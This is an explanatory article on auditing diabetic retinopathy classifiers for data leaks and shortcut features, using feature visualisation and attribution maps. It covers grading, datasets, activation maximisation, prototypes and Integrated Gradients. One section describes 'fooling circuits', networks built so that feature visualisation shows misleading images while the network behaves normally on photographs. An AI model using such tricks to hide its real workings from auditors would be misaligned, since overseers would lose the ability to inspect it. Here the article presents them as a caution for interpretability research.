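# Using feature visualisation and attribution maps to find data leaks and shortcut features in diabetic retinopathy classifiers

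## Diabetic retinopathy classifiers and how data can mislead them

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of vision loss worldwide. The early stages usually cause no symptoms, and treatment works best before sight is lost, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Most countries have too few specialists to provide them. Neural networks can do part of this work. They analyse a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye, and output a severity grade or a recommendation to see a specialist.

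A diabetic retinopathy classifier can score well without having learned to recognise the disease. If most of the diseased eyes in its training data come from one clinic, the network can learn to tell the clinics apart, and its grades will be right more often than chance as long as that pattern holds. Two families of methods may expose the problem. Feature visualisation shows what a network, or one part of it, responds to, using either synthetic images or the real images that activate it most strongly. An attribution map estimates how much each pixel or region of a single photograph contributed to the network's output. Interpreting either kind of picture requires knowing which features the network should use and which others it could have learned from the data.

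### The disease and its grades

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025), citing the International Diabetes Federation, reports that about 103 million of the 537 million people with diabetes in 2021 had DR. High blood glucose injures the cells that surround and line the retina's capillaries. The capillaries then weaken, leak and bleed, leaving visible lesions.

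A microaneurysm is a small bulge in a capillary and appears as a red dot. A haemorrhage is blood that has leaked from a vessel, and usually appears as a larger red spot with an irregular edge. The Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, whose scale researchers still use, set the boundary between the two at 125 microns, an eighth of a millimetre, according to *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms*. Hard exudates are yellowish deposits from leaking vessels. Soft exudates, or cotton-wool spots, are pale patches where nerve fibres have swollen from lack of blood. Later, the veins may look like strings of beads, and abnormal small vessels appear within the retina. In the last stage, fragile new vessels grow (neovascularisation) and may bleed in front of the retina or into the vitreous, the jelly that fills the eye.

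Most clinics grade all this on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale, which simplified the research scale in 2002. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, sets out its criteria:

| Grade | Name | What the grader must find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DR | No abnormality |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms alone, such as dot or blot haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton-wool spots, but no sign of grade 3 |
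| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or definite venous beading in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one; no sign of grade 4 |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous or in front of the retina |

Referable DR means grade 2 or worse, which calls for a specialist's examination. Macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of vision, has a separate grade.

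Experts disagree about how to grade photographs, even though the written criteria are precise. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Working alone, each specialist had found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel later graded as moderate or worse. They often disagreed about whether a single red dot was a microaneurysm, which means grade 1 if the eye shows nothing else, or a haemorrhage, which means grade 2 and referral to a specialist.

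### From photograph to grade

Diabetic retinopathy is usually graded with a convolutional neural network. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images* (2015), written by the entrant who finished fifth of almost 700 teams in a competition that year on the data-science website Kaggle, lists every layer of a network small enough to follow.

The input is a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter is a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each colour, and it slides over the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. This produces a map of 256 by 256 numbers, which are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Pooling layers then shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Later filters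 work on the maps of earlier ones, so they can combine edges and dots into vessels and lesions. After thirteen layers of filters and five of pooling, 256 maps remain, each 7 by 7. The final layers combine these numbers with those from the patient's other eye and give five probabilities per eye, one for each grade.

The network learns its filters from photographs with known grades. For each photograph, training measures how far the network's probabilities are from the known grade, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Krause and colleagues did this with more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people. Because the error measures only how well the probabilities match the grade, the network can reduce it by using a haemorrhage that predicts grade 2 or a speck of dust that happens to predict grade 2, and ordinary training has no term that distinguishes between them.

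Krause and colleagues turn the classifier's probabilities into a grade by checking each level of disease in turn, starting with the most severe. If the probability of proliferative disease passes a set threshold, the photograph gets grade 4. If not, they check severe, then moderate, then mild, and a photograph that passes none of the thresholds gets grade 0.

Image resolution limits which features the network can use. A microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less in a 299 by 299 image, but it covers about seven at 779 by 779, the resolution Krause and colleagues adopted. They found that performance improved little above roughly 450 by 450. A network that does well on much smaller images is unlikely to rely on the finest lesions, so it is worth checking which features it uses instead.

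### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in this research. Kaggle EyePACS, the collection from the 2015 competition, comes from a screening programme that began in California. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues were still training on it in 2025, in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*. Its photographs range from 211 by 320 pixels to 3456 by 5184 because the clinics used many cameras. Of the 35,126 training images, 73.5% have grade 0 (no DR), 7% grade 1, 15% grade 2 and under 5% one of the two highest grades. A program that always answered "no DR" would be right on almost three images in four, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

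A second Kaggle competition, in 2019, was named after the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS). The photographs came from the Aravind Eye Care System in India, which the society thanks in *Big Data DR Challenge*. According to the listing *APTOS 2019 diabetic retinopathy dataset*, imaging conditions varied and one clinician graded each image.

Messidor-2, from France, came without DR grades. Many researchers use the grades that Krause and colleagues released after their specialists had resolved every disagreement. These labels are probably the most carefully assigned of the five.

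The Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD) is small, but it includes lesion outlines, which the larger sets lack. A master's student outlined every lesion on 81 of the photographs, and two retinal specialists reviewed the outlines (Porwal, Pachade and colleagues, 2018, *Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD)*). Researchers can use these outlines to measure whether a region highlighted by an attribution map covers a lesion.

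*mBRSET, a Mobile Brazilian Retinal Dataset* (Nakayama, Zago Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the newest of the five datasets. Trained staff without medical qualifications took the photographs with a smartphone-based camera at a diabetes campaign in Itabuna. The files include each patient's age, sex, schooling, insurance and other illnesses.

| Dataset | Size | Country | Cameras | Graders | Source |
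|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS | 88,702 images, 44,351 people | United States | Many models | One clinician per image | Djoumessi and colleagues |
| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 training and 1,928 test images | India | Various | One clinician per image | *APTOS 2019 diabetic retinopathy dataset* |
| Messidor-2 | 1,748 images, 874 people | France | 45-degree field of view | Three retina specialists, by consensus | Biswas and colleagues |
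| IDRiD | 516 images | India, one eye clinic | One Kowa tabletop model | Medical experts | Porwal and colleagues |
| mBRSET | 5,164 images, 1,291 people | Brazil, one city | One handheld model | Two ophthalmologists, a third for disputes | Nakayama and colleagues |

### How a rule that ignores the retina can score well

Suppose clinic A supplies 1,000 photographs, 700 of which show disease, and clinic B supplies another 1,000, 200 of which do. A rule based only on the clinic could label every photograph from A as diseased and every photograph from B as healthy.

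Sensitivity is the share of diseased photographs that a classifier labels as diseased. Of the 900 diseased photographs, the rule correctly labels the 700 from A, so its sensitivity is 700/900, or 78%. Specificity is the share of healthy photographs that a classifier labels as healthy. Of the 1,100 healthy photographs, the rule correctly labels the 800 from B, so its specificity is 800/1,100, or 73%.

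For a classifier that gives a score, sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy photographs that the classifier wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that a random diseased photograph scores higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counted as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

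Under the clinic rule, the diseased photograph scores higher when it comes from A and the healthy one comes from B. The chance of that is 7/9 × 8/11, or 0.566. The two tie when they come from the same clinic, which has a chance of 0.374. Ties count as half in the AUC, so they add 0.187, for a total of about 0.75.

Within each of clinics A and B, every photograph gets the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The rule cannot separate sick patients from healthy ones at the same clinic, which is what a doctor there would want it to do.

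The usual test does not catch this. If researchers pool the 2,000 photographs and test on a random fifth held out from training, that fifth will have about the same mix of clinics and disease, and the AUC will again be about 0.75. The score collapses only when that mix changes. If clinic A instead has 200 diseased eyes in 1,000 and clinic B has 700, the same rule has a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 27%, which is much worse than guessing.

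These numbers are invented, but pooling real datasets can produce the same pattern. About 27% of the EyePACS training photographs show some DR, while Djoumessi and colleagues count about 67% in IDRiD. Merging the two to get more training data recreates the situation with clinics A and B, because the datasets have different rates of DR and can be told apart by their different cameras.

An AUC of 0.75 would be far below the 0.986 that Krause and colleagues report for referable DR. But a trained network can use both the clinic and the lesions, in which case the clinic raises or lowers the score that the lesions alone would give. This puts patients at clinic B with a few faint microaneurysms at a disadvantage, because their scores start too low.

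### Ways for the wrong information to get in

To apply the clinic rule, a classifier must recognise the clinic, and several features of a photograph can identify it. One is an artefact, a mark made by the equipment or the processing rather than the eye, such as a spot from dust on the lens. Nakayama and colleagues, who also count poor focus and uneven lighting as artefacts, found them in 82.7% of the mBRSET images, although they judged 94.3% of the images good enough to assess. Artefacts can mislead people too. When Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of three ophthalmologists with the specialists' consensus, artefacts accounted for 20% of the 193 disagreements. The specialists noted that the same lens marks, some of them much like microaneurysms, appeared in image after image. Biswas and colleagues noticed such recurring spots in IDRiD as well.

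Dust that appears equally often in images of healthy and diseased eyes adds noise but doesn't help predict the grade. If it is more common at some grades than others, it becomes an acquisition leak, which is any information about the label that comes from how someone took, cropped or stored the image. Some of these leaks are easy to see. In EyePACS, some images have a small square, triangular or round notch at the edge and others have none. *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019) reproduces the competition organisers' advice to use the notch to tell whether an image is upside down. If the clinics whose cameras leave a notch also see sicker patients, the notch predicts the grade.

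Other leaks, such as a colour cast or a slight loss of sharpness, cover the whole photograph, so there is no single region for a heatmap to highlight. Some leaks are invisible to a person once the software has resized every photograph to the same square. An enlarged small photograph is smoother than a shrunken large one, and different compression settings may leave faint regularities in the pixels. Stretching a wide photograph into a square also turns the round retina into an oval, whose shape reveals the photograph's original proportions.

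The 2015 competition entry gave the network the original width and height of each photograph as two extra inputs, alongside the features its filters extracted. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images* acknowledges that the author never tested whether they helped. Image size depends on the camera, so if the camera used correlates with the grade, those two numbers leak information about the grade. An attribution map over the pixels could not show this leak, because the numbers enter the network separately, but a model trained only on the file's metadata could.

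A confounder is a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis, such as clinic or age. Age changes the look of the retina, and older patients have often had diabetes for longer. Fernandes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement and Assessment of Shortcuts in Ophthalmological Retinal Imaging Exams*, trained networks on mBRSET photographs to tell whether a patient was over 50, and the best reached an AUC of 0.91. The best AUC for sex was 0.77, and they predicted insurance status no better than chance. They also detected referable DR with an AUC of 0.94 from images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Haemorrhages and exudates large enough to remain visible at that size could explain this result, and age could explain part of it. The camera model could not, because all the photographs come from the same one. A DR classifier could therefore use age, although these results do not prove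 that one does.

"Shortcut" is the broader term for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the classifier will be used. The notch in the EyePACS images would be a shortcut for a classifier intended for a rural screening van whose camera leaves no notch. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where the classifier is used as well as on the training data, so a classifier that is safe in one hospital may be useless in another.

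Contamination is a different problem, in which the same image, eye or patient appears in both the training and the test data. EyePACS has two photographs for each person, one per eye, and a person's two eyes tend to have similar grades. If the left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set, a network that has memorised the patient can grade the right eye correctly without detecting disease. Djoumessi and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's photographs on one side of the split.

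Feature visualisation and attribution maps are not well suited to finding contamination, because it need not leave any particular mark in the image. A network that has memorised an eye may rely on its vessels and haemorrhages, and an attribution map would highlight them just as it would for a network that has learned to recognise the disease. The problem is in how patients were split between the training and test sets, and the direct way to find it is to search for duplicate images and patient numbers across the sets.

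### When an odd highlight is not an error

When an attribution map highlights a place with no known lesion, the network may have found a shortcut, but there are at least three other explanations.

Lesion outlines record only what an annotator saw, so a lesion may be present but unmarked. In the comparison by Krause and colleagues, missed microaneurysms were the most common cause of error among the ophthalmologists, accounting for 36% of the disagreements. When Djoumessi and colleagues had three ophthalmologists mark every lesion on 65 photographs, the marks differed enough that the researchers called the task challenging.

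A sign of retinopathy may be spread out. Venous beading, for example, changes the shape of a whole vein, and beading in two quadrants is enough for grade 3. An attribution map that highlights the veins can therefore be correct, even if it looks as though the classifier failed to find lesions.

The sign may instead be legitimate but missing from the usual list. The graders of mBRSET assigned grade 4 to eyes with scars from panretinal laser treatment, which doctors use against proliferative disease. Cleland's table of the international criteria does not include these scars. If a network trained on mBRSET responds to them by predicting grade 4, its output matches the labels. Under a protocol that grades only the lesions now present, the same network might overgrade patients whose treatment had worked.

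Highlighted vessels are the hardest to interpret. The classifier may be detecting beading, which is a sign of DR, or the effects of age or high blood pressure. High blood pressure damages retinal vessels independently of DR, and 71% of the mBRSET patients reported having it. The attribution map would look much the same in each case. Telling these apart requires changing the suspected feature to see whether the predicted grade changes, then checking whether the feature is still associated with DR in patients from elsewhere.

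## Feature visualisation: synthesising images that a classifier scores highly

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on a border notch or a lens mark only once they suspect that it does. Feature visualisation can suggest such features to test. Its synthetic form, activation maximisation, builds an image that makes one of a trained network's outputs as high as possible. If a retinopathy network has learned that a notch predicts grade 4, an image built to raise the grade 4 score may contain notches. The method needs the network's weights but no photographs, so a hospital with the weights could apply it to a classifier even if it has never seen the training data.

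### Climbing the score

Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts an image to raise one of the network's scores, such as its score for grade 4. The image starts as random noise. A program calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which is a list with one number for every colour value in the image, or 786,432 numbers at 512 by 512 pixels. Each number gives the rate at which the score would change as that value increased. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which raises the score a little. The new image has a different gradient, so the program recalculates it before each further step. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the noise has become a picture with a far higher score.

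In practice researchers also subtract a penalty, so the aim is to find the image x that maximises

S(x) − λR(x)

where S(x) is the score, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for images less like photographs, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Each step is then

x ← x + η∇[S(x) − λR(x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η is the step size.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualisation in 2009. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to generate an image for each of a classifier's classes, with a penalty on large pixel values.

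S can also be the output of a single filter, either at one position or over its whole map, as in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). For classes, Olah and colleagues recommend maximising the logit, the number a network computes for each class before converting these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual explanation is that a probability can rise because the evidence for the other classes falls. An image could then score highly for grade 4 by containing nothing typical of grades 0 to 3, without showing any sign of proliferative disease. Olah and colleagues add that probabilities may just be harder to optimise.

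### Why the image needs constraints

Without a penalty, the score rises but the image is mostly noise, with fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next and resemble nothing in a photograph. Training adjusted the network's responses only to photographs, a tiny fraction of all possible images, so its responses to other images can be almost anything. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to pooling layers and to filters that move several pixels at a time, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The 2015 competition network uses both.

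Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image slightly after each step, reduces noise in the synthesised image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints and obtained clearer pictures. But blurring also weakens real edges, which is a serious problem in a fundus photograph, where a microaneurysm may be only a few pixels wide. A heavily blurred image for grade 1 could lack microaneurysms even if the network detects them.

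With random movement, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by random amounts before each step, so a pattern survives only if it raises the score in several slightly different positions. Noise that depends on exact alignment with the pooling grid tends to cancel out. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. Large random movements will also weaken a leaked feature that depends on exact position, such as a notch that the network responds to only at one point on the border.

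The program can also store the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. With suitable scaling, the fine waves no longer dominate the adjustments. The same method separates colours that usually vary together, using correlations that Olah and colleagues measured in the training set. Reusing colour settings from everyday photographs on orange-red retinas could add a tint that came from the settings and not from the classifier. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether using waves only speeds up the optimisation or also changes the final image.

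The most realistic pictures come from searching only among images that a generative network, trained on real images, can produce. But it is then unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. A generator trained on photographs in which notches accompany severe disease could add a notch next to the haemorrhages even if the classifier ignored notches.

### The real photographs with the highest scores

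A much simpler approach is to run every available photograph through the network and look at those that score highest. These are real images, and they show the range of things a unit responds to. A researcher can also look at photographs with middling and low scores, which activation maximisation doesn't normally provide.

The highest-scoring real photographs may not show which features the network uses, because features occur together in them. If notches and severe disease came from the same clinics, the twenty photographs with the highest grade 4 scores would tend to show both haemorrhages and notches, whether the network used one or both. A synthetic image should contain a notch only if the notch, or something like it, raises the score. Olah and colleagues give this as the main reason to optimise an image.

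The two approaches also correct each other. In one of their examples, a synthetic image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The real photographs that activated the unit supported this, and they included a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

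Grade 4 also covers more than one finding, since an eye can qualify through new vessels or bleeding into the vitreous. A single synthetic image may show only the feature that raises the score most easily and omit a leak that also raises it. Running the method from different starting noise and rewarding variety among the images reduce that risk but don't remove it.

### A classifier with two features

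A toy example shows what the synthetic image can and cannot reveal. Suppose that two numbers describe each photograph: L, the amount of lesion, and N, the prominence of a notch at the border. The classifier's score is

S = 3L + 4N

and the penalty is half the squared length, ½(L² + N²), with λ = 1. The gradient of score minus penalty is then (3 − L, 4 − N). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the climb goes to (1.5, 2), then (2.25, 3), then (2.625, 3.5), and settles at (3, 4), where the gradient is zero. The finished picture contains more notch than lesion, and someone looking at it could reasonably conclude that the classifier is mostly a notch detector.

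If real photographs vary by 2 in L but by only 0.1 in N, lesions move the score by 3 × 2 = 6 and notches move it by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so lesions matter fifteen times as much on these photographs. The picture shows what could raise the score, which can differ from what usually raises it in real photographs.

This is still useful to know, because if another clinic's camera produced notches with N = 2, they would add 8 to the score, more than the full usual difference in lesions would. But finding out whether the notch affects grades now requires measuring how much it varies in real photographs.

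Feature visualisation can also understate how much a feature affects the scores of real photographs. If a colour cast C is added with a weight of 1 and included in the penalty, the best image becomes (3, 4, 1), with the colour cast as the faintest feature. But if C varies by 10 across real photographs, it moves the score by 10, more than the lesions and the notch together. A weak tint across a whole photograph can behave like this because each pixel contributes little but there are hundreds of thousands of them.

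The penalty affects the result as much as the weights do. Doubling the penalty on the notch alone moves the original optimum from (3, 4) to (3, 2), so the lesion now dominates even though the classifier is unchanged. A penalty on sharp edges could similarly suppress a real notch. Before concluding that a network ignores the border, a researcher should repeat the visualisation with weaker penalties.

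### What a leak would look like

A border leak might appear in the synthetic image as notches or corners, possibly scattered across it because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A network that had learned a camera's colours might produce an overall tint. Dust on a lens might appear as a repeated dark spot, and stretching could leave an oval outline instead of a round one.

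None of these would be conclusive alone. Every fundus photograph has a border, so a curved edge could appear in the images for all five grades. Comparing grades is more informative. For example, corners that appear in the grade 4 image but not in the grade 0 image would be worth investigating.

Other leaks would be nearly impossible to see in a synthetic image. Faint compression traces would look much like the noise that blurring and random movement are meant to remove. The 2015 competition network also received the image dimensions separately, and a program that changes only the pixels could not reveal a leak through them.

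Even a clear pattern may be hard to identify. Most people can recognise a distorted dog's face, but a field of small red dots in an image synthesised for grade 2 could represent microaneurysms, small haemorrhages or dust. The specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues disagreed about such dots even in real photographs. Synthetic images are harder to interpret because they may have no recognisable vessels and there is no second photograph from the same camera for comparison, so a reader who expects lesions may well interpret the dots as lesions.

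### The case against trusting the images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that a synthetic image may have little to do with how the network processes photographs. They began by building networks in which the two are unrelated.

Their "fooling circuit" starts with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. This is easy because activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather signal and blocks the doughnut signal. For a synthetic image, it does the opposite. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary use, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut.

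They repeated this across the last layer of Inception-V1, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This swapped the pictures between classes but lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit let them make the units display the Mona Lisa. Another method used extra units that stay at zero for natural images and switch on only at the extreme activations that optimisation reaches. In another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same picture without changing accuracy.

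A regulator that inspects a company's retinopathy classifier might face this threat, but a team that inspects its own doesn't, because nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether such deception will become realistic, but they advise against relying on feature visualisation to audit a network someone else has trained.

Their test of an unaltered network matters more for finding accidental leaks. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how Inception-V1 recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations layer by layer. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for synthetic images were about as similar to those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. For a retinopathy network, a similar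 result would mean that the synthetic image scored highly for grade 4 without activating most of the intermediate features that photographs of diseased eyes activate.

They also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the highest and lowest points of a function. For example, if the toy classifier has no penalty and L and N range from 0 to 1, its score 3L + 4N is highest at (1, 1), where it is 7, and lowest at (0, 0), where it is 0. A different classifier with the score 6L + N has the same highest and lowest points and the same scores there. But for a photograph with a full lesion and no notch, the first classifier gives 3 and the second gives 6. Someone who saw only the extremes could not tell whether that photograph would score nearer the top or the bottom.

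Geirhos and colleagues show that the same holds for neural networks in general. However someone interprets the two extreme images, there is always another network with the same extremes for which the predictions fail. The earlier optimum of (3, 4) revealed the toy classifier's weights only because the reader knew that the score was a simple sum and knew the exact penalty, and nobody has that knowledge about a trained retinopathy network.

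The theorem rules out a guarantee, but feature visualisation can still be useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion about it, and always together with real images and other methods. In leak detection, a notch in a synthetic image is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier uses the notch, but the search for leaks should continue even if the image looks clean.

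### Prototype generation and later replies

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) answered these criticisms a few months later with a version of activation maximisation that aims to keep the network's internal activations close to those produced by photographs. They call the resulting image a prototype of the class. Their program first adjusts random noise until the network gives every class roughly the same probability, so that the optimisation doesn't start closer to some classes than others. It then raises the chosen logit over 512 steps, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly rotating, rescaling and shifting the image. It changes the pixels directly because the authors found that the wave form made the images less representative of the class.

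They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two inputs put a layer's units in the same order of activation and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each of eleven ImageNet classes, they compared the prototype with the average activations of 100 photographs:

| Network | Prototype | Photographs of the same class | Photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
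| InceptionV1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On average, the prototypes were closer to the typical activations than individual photographs were. This answers part of the objection, but the comparison favours the prototypes. An image that blends the features of many photographs can be closer to their average than any one of them is, even if the network never processes a real photograph that way. Geirhos and colleagues compared images with each other, not with an average. Tagade and Rumbelow had also chosen their random movements, from 125 combinations, by how much they improved this same correlation, although for goldfish, which were not among the eleven test classes. Even with these advantages, the prototypes were closer than the photographs in only 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers.

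Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they do not solve the problem of fooling circuits. They respond to the theorem by pointing out that a test set offers no guarantee either, since two networks can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. That is true, but test photographs usually resemble those the classifier will have to grade, and an image synthesised to score highly may not.

Their best evidence for the method is a pair of predictions. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would be less accurate on dark-skinned people in gowns. They tested it on 50 internet photographs of each group, and accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. Chance alone could produce a 12.5-point gap in groups of this size. The number of images scored must also have been different, because 72.5%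 of 50 is not a whole number. They did find that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training photographs, which is consistent with the prototype.

The face was also much weaker in the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap. They therefore predicted that adding a face would make the network mistake caps for gowns. Accuracy fell from 92.3% for caps without a face to 70.5% for caps with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They used synthetic images to identify a possible shortcut, then tested it on real photographs. A suspected notch would require the same steps.

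Fundus photographs would need different settings. The random movements that Tagade and Rumbelow chose include rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image's width. These suit an object that can appear anywhere in an image, such as a goldfish, better than a notch at a fixed point on the border. Leap Labs, where both authors worked, suggests in its software documentation turning the movements off for images in which position matters, such as brain scans, but labels that option highly experimental. The method could also miss a leak among genuine signs of disease. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which included prototype generation among its entries on planted triggers, cautions that the method probably needs larger batches and careful tuning when a class has many natural features.

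Later methods rely more heavily on real or realistic images. *VITAL* (2025) uses real photographs as references and tests whether CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, assigns its images to the correct class. This test measures how recognisable an image is. For leak detection it could favour the wrong images, because an accurate visualisation of a network that detects notches should not look like a typical diseased eye. *ProDG* (2026), intended for privacy-restricted fields such as healthcare, produces prototypes from a frozen classifier using the image generator FLUX, without access to training data. The images still depend on what FLUX can draw, so it is again unclear which details come from the classifier.

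### Use on retinopathy classifiers

Leap Labs promotes prototypes as a way to catch such errors before a network goes into use. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, since it said in the discussion of its launch post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, that it expected to earn money by selling access to its software. In its documentation, the company suggests that a prototype could reveal whether a network that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides relies on laboratory markings instead of cell shape. This example is hypothetical, with no trained network, images or results, and the documentation contains no retinopathy case.

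Work on a real retinopathy network goes back at least to Kalmeijer's 2016 thesis, *Visualizing Features Learned by Convolutional Neural Networks*. The thesis concludes mainly that the network used features similar to those clinicians use, but it bases this on maps of individual photographs rather than on activation maximisation.

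## Attribution maps: measuring how much each pixel counts

Attribution maps address why a network gave a particular eye grade 4. Activation maximisation cannot explain this because it works without a photograph. Each attribution method defines a pixel's contribution to the score differently, and the definition determines which leaks its maps can show.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the simplest attribution map in the same 2013 paper as their synthetic images. It uses the same gradient as activation maximisation, but the program calculates it at a real photograph and displays it instead of adding it to the image. The value for pixel i is

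∂S/∂x_i

where x_i is the pixel's brightness. The program usually combines the values for a pixel's three colours into one.

The earlier toy classifier, S = 3L + 4N for lesions and a notch, has the gradient (3, 4) for every photograph. Even a photograph without a notch gets a 4 for the notch, because adding one would raise the score. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a feature, not how much the feature contributes to the current score. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value comes closer to measuring that contribution, and for the toy classifier the products add up exactly to the score.

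That works because the toy score is a simple sum. In a real network the gradient can vanish where a feature matters most. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a classifier's score rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of haemorrhage, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For an eye with x = 2, a little more or less blood doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the haemorrhage is the only reason the score is not 0. A leak strong enough to determine the grade could be missing from a gradient map for the same reason.

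### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is Integrated Gradients, which uses the gradients at many points on the way to the photograph. The user chooses a baseline image x′, often black, to represent the absence of information. The program fades gradually from the baseline to the photograph x and calculates the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

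IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the haemorrhage example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the score.

This is an instance of a general property called completeness. The values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's:

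Σ_i IG_i(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

If the baseline scores close to zero, the map divides the entire score among the pixels. Completeness also lets us check the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the pixels' total within 5% of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, and they recommend adding steps if it is further off.

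Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose L measures the lesions in a photograph, N measures a notch, and a network's score is the smaller of the two, so it responds only when both are present. For a photograph with L = 3 and N = 1, and a baseline with neither, Integrated Gradients gives the notch the entire score of 1 and the lesions nothing. N is smaller than L all along the path, so only an increase in N would raise the score. A method from game theory, which adds the features in every possible order and averages the results, gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use an abstract version of this example, consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. A researcher who saw only the Integrated Gradients result might wrongly conclude that the network does not need the lesions.

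They also applied Integrated Gradients to a retinopathy network that Gulshan and colleagues published in 2016. In the photograph they show, the high values cluster on a few spots that appear to be lesions, with negative values inside each lesion and positive values around its edge. They conclude that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. That may be right, but their black baseline could also produce a negative centre.

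### What the baseline hides

Where the photograph and the baseline match, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero, so the pixel gets zero attribution no matter how the network uses it, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in *A Note about* (2018). Fundus photographs usually show the retina as a bright disc surrounded by black, so with a black baseline, the black area gets zero attribution even if the network uses it.

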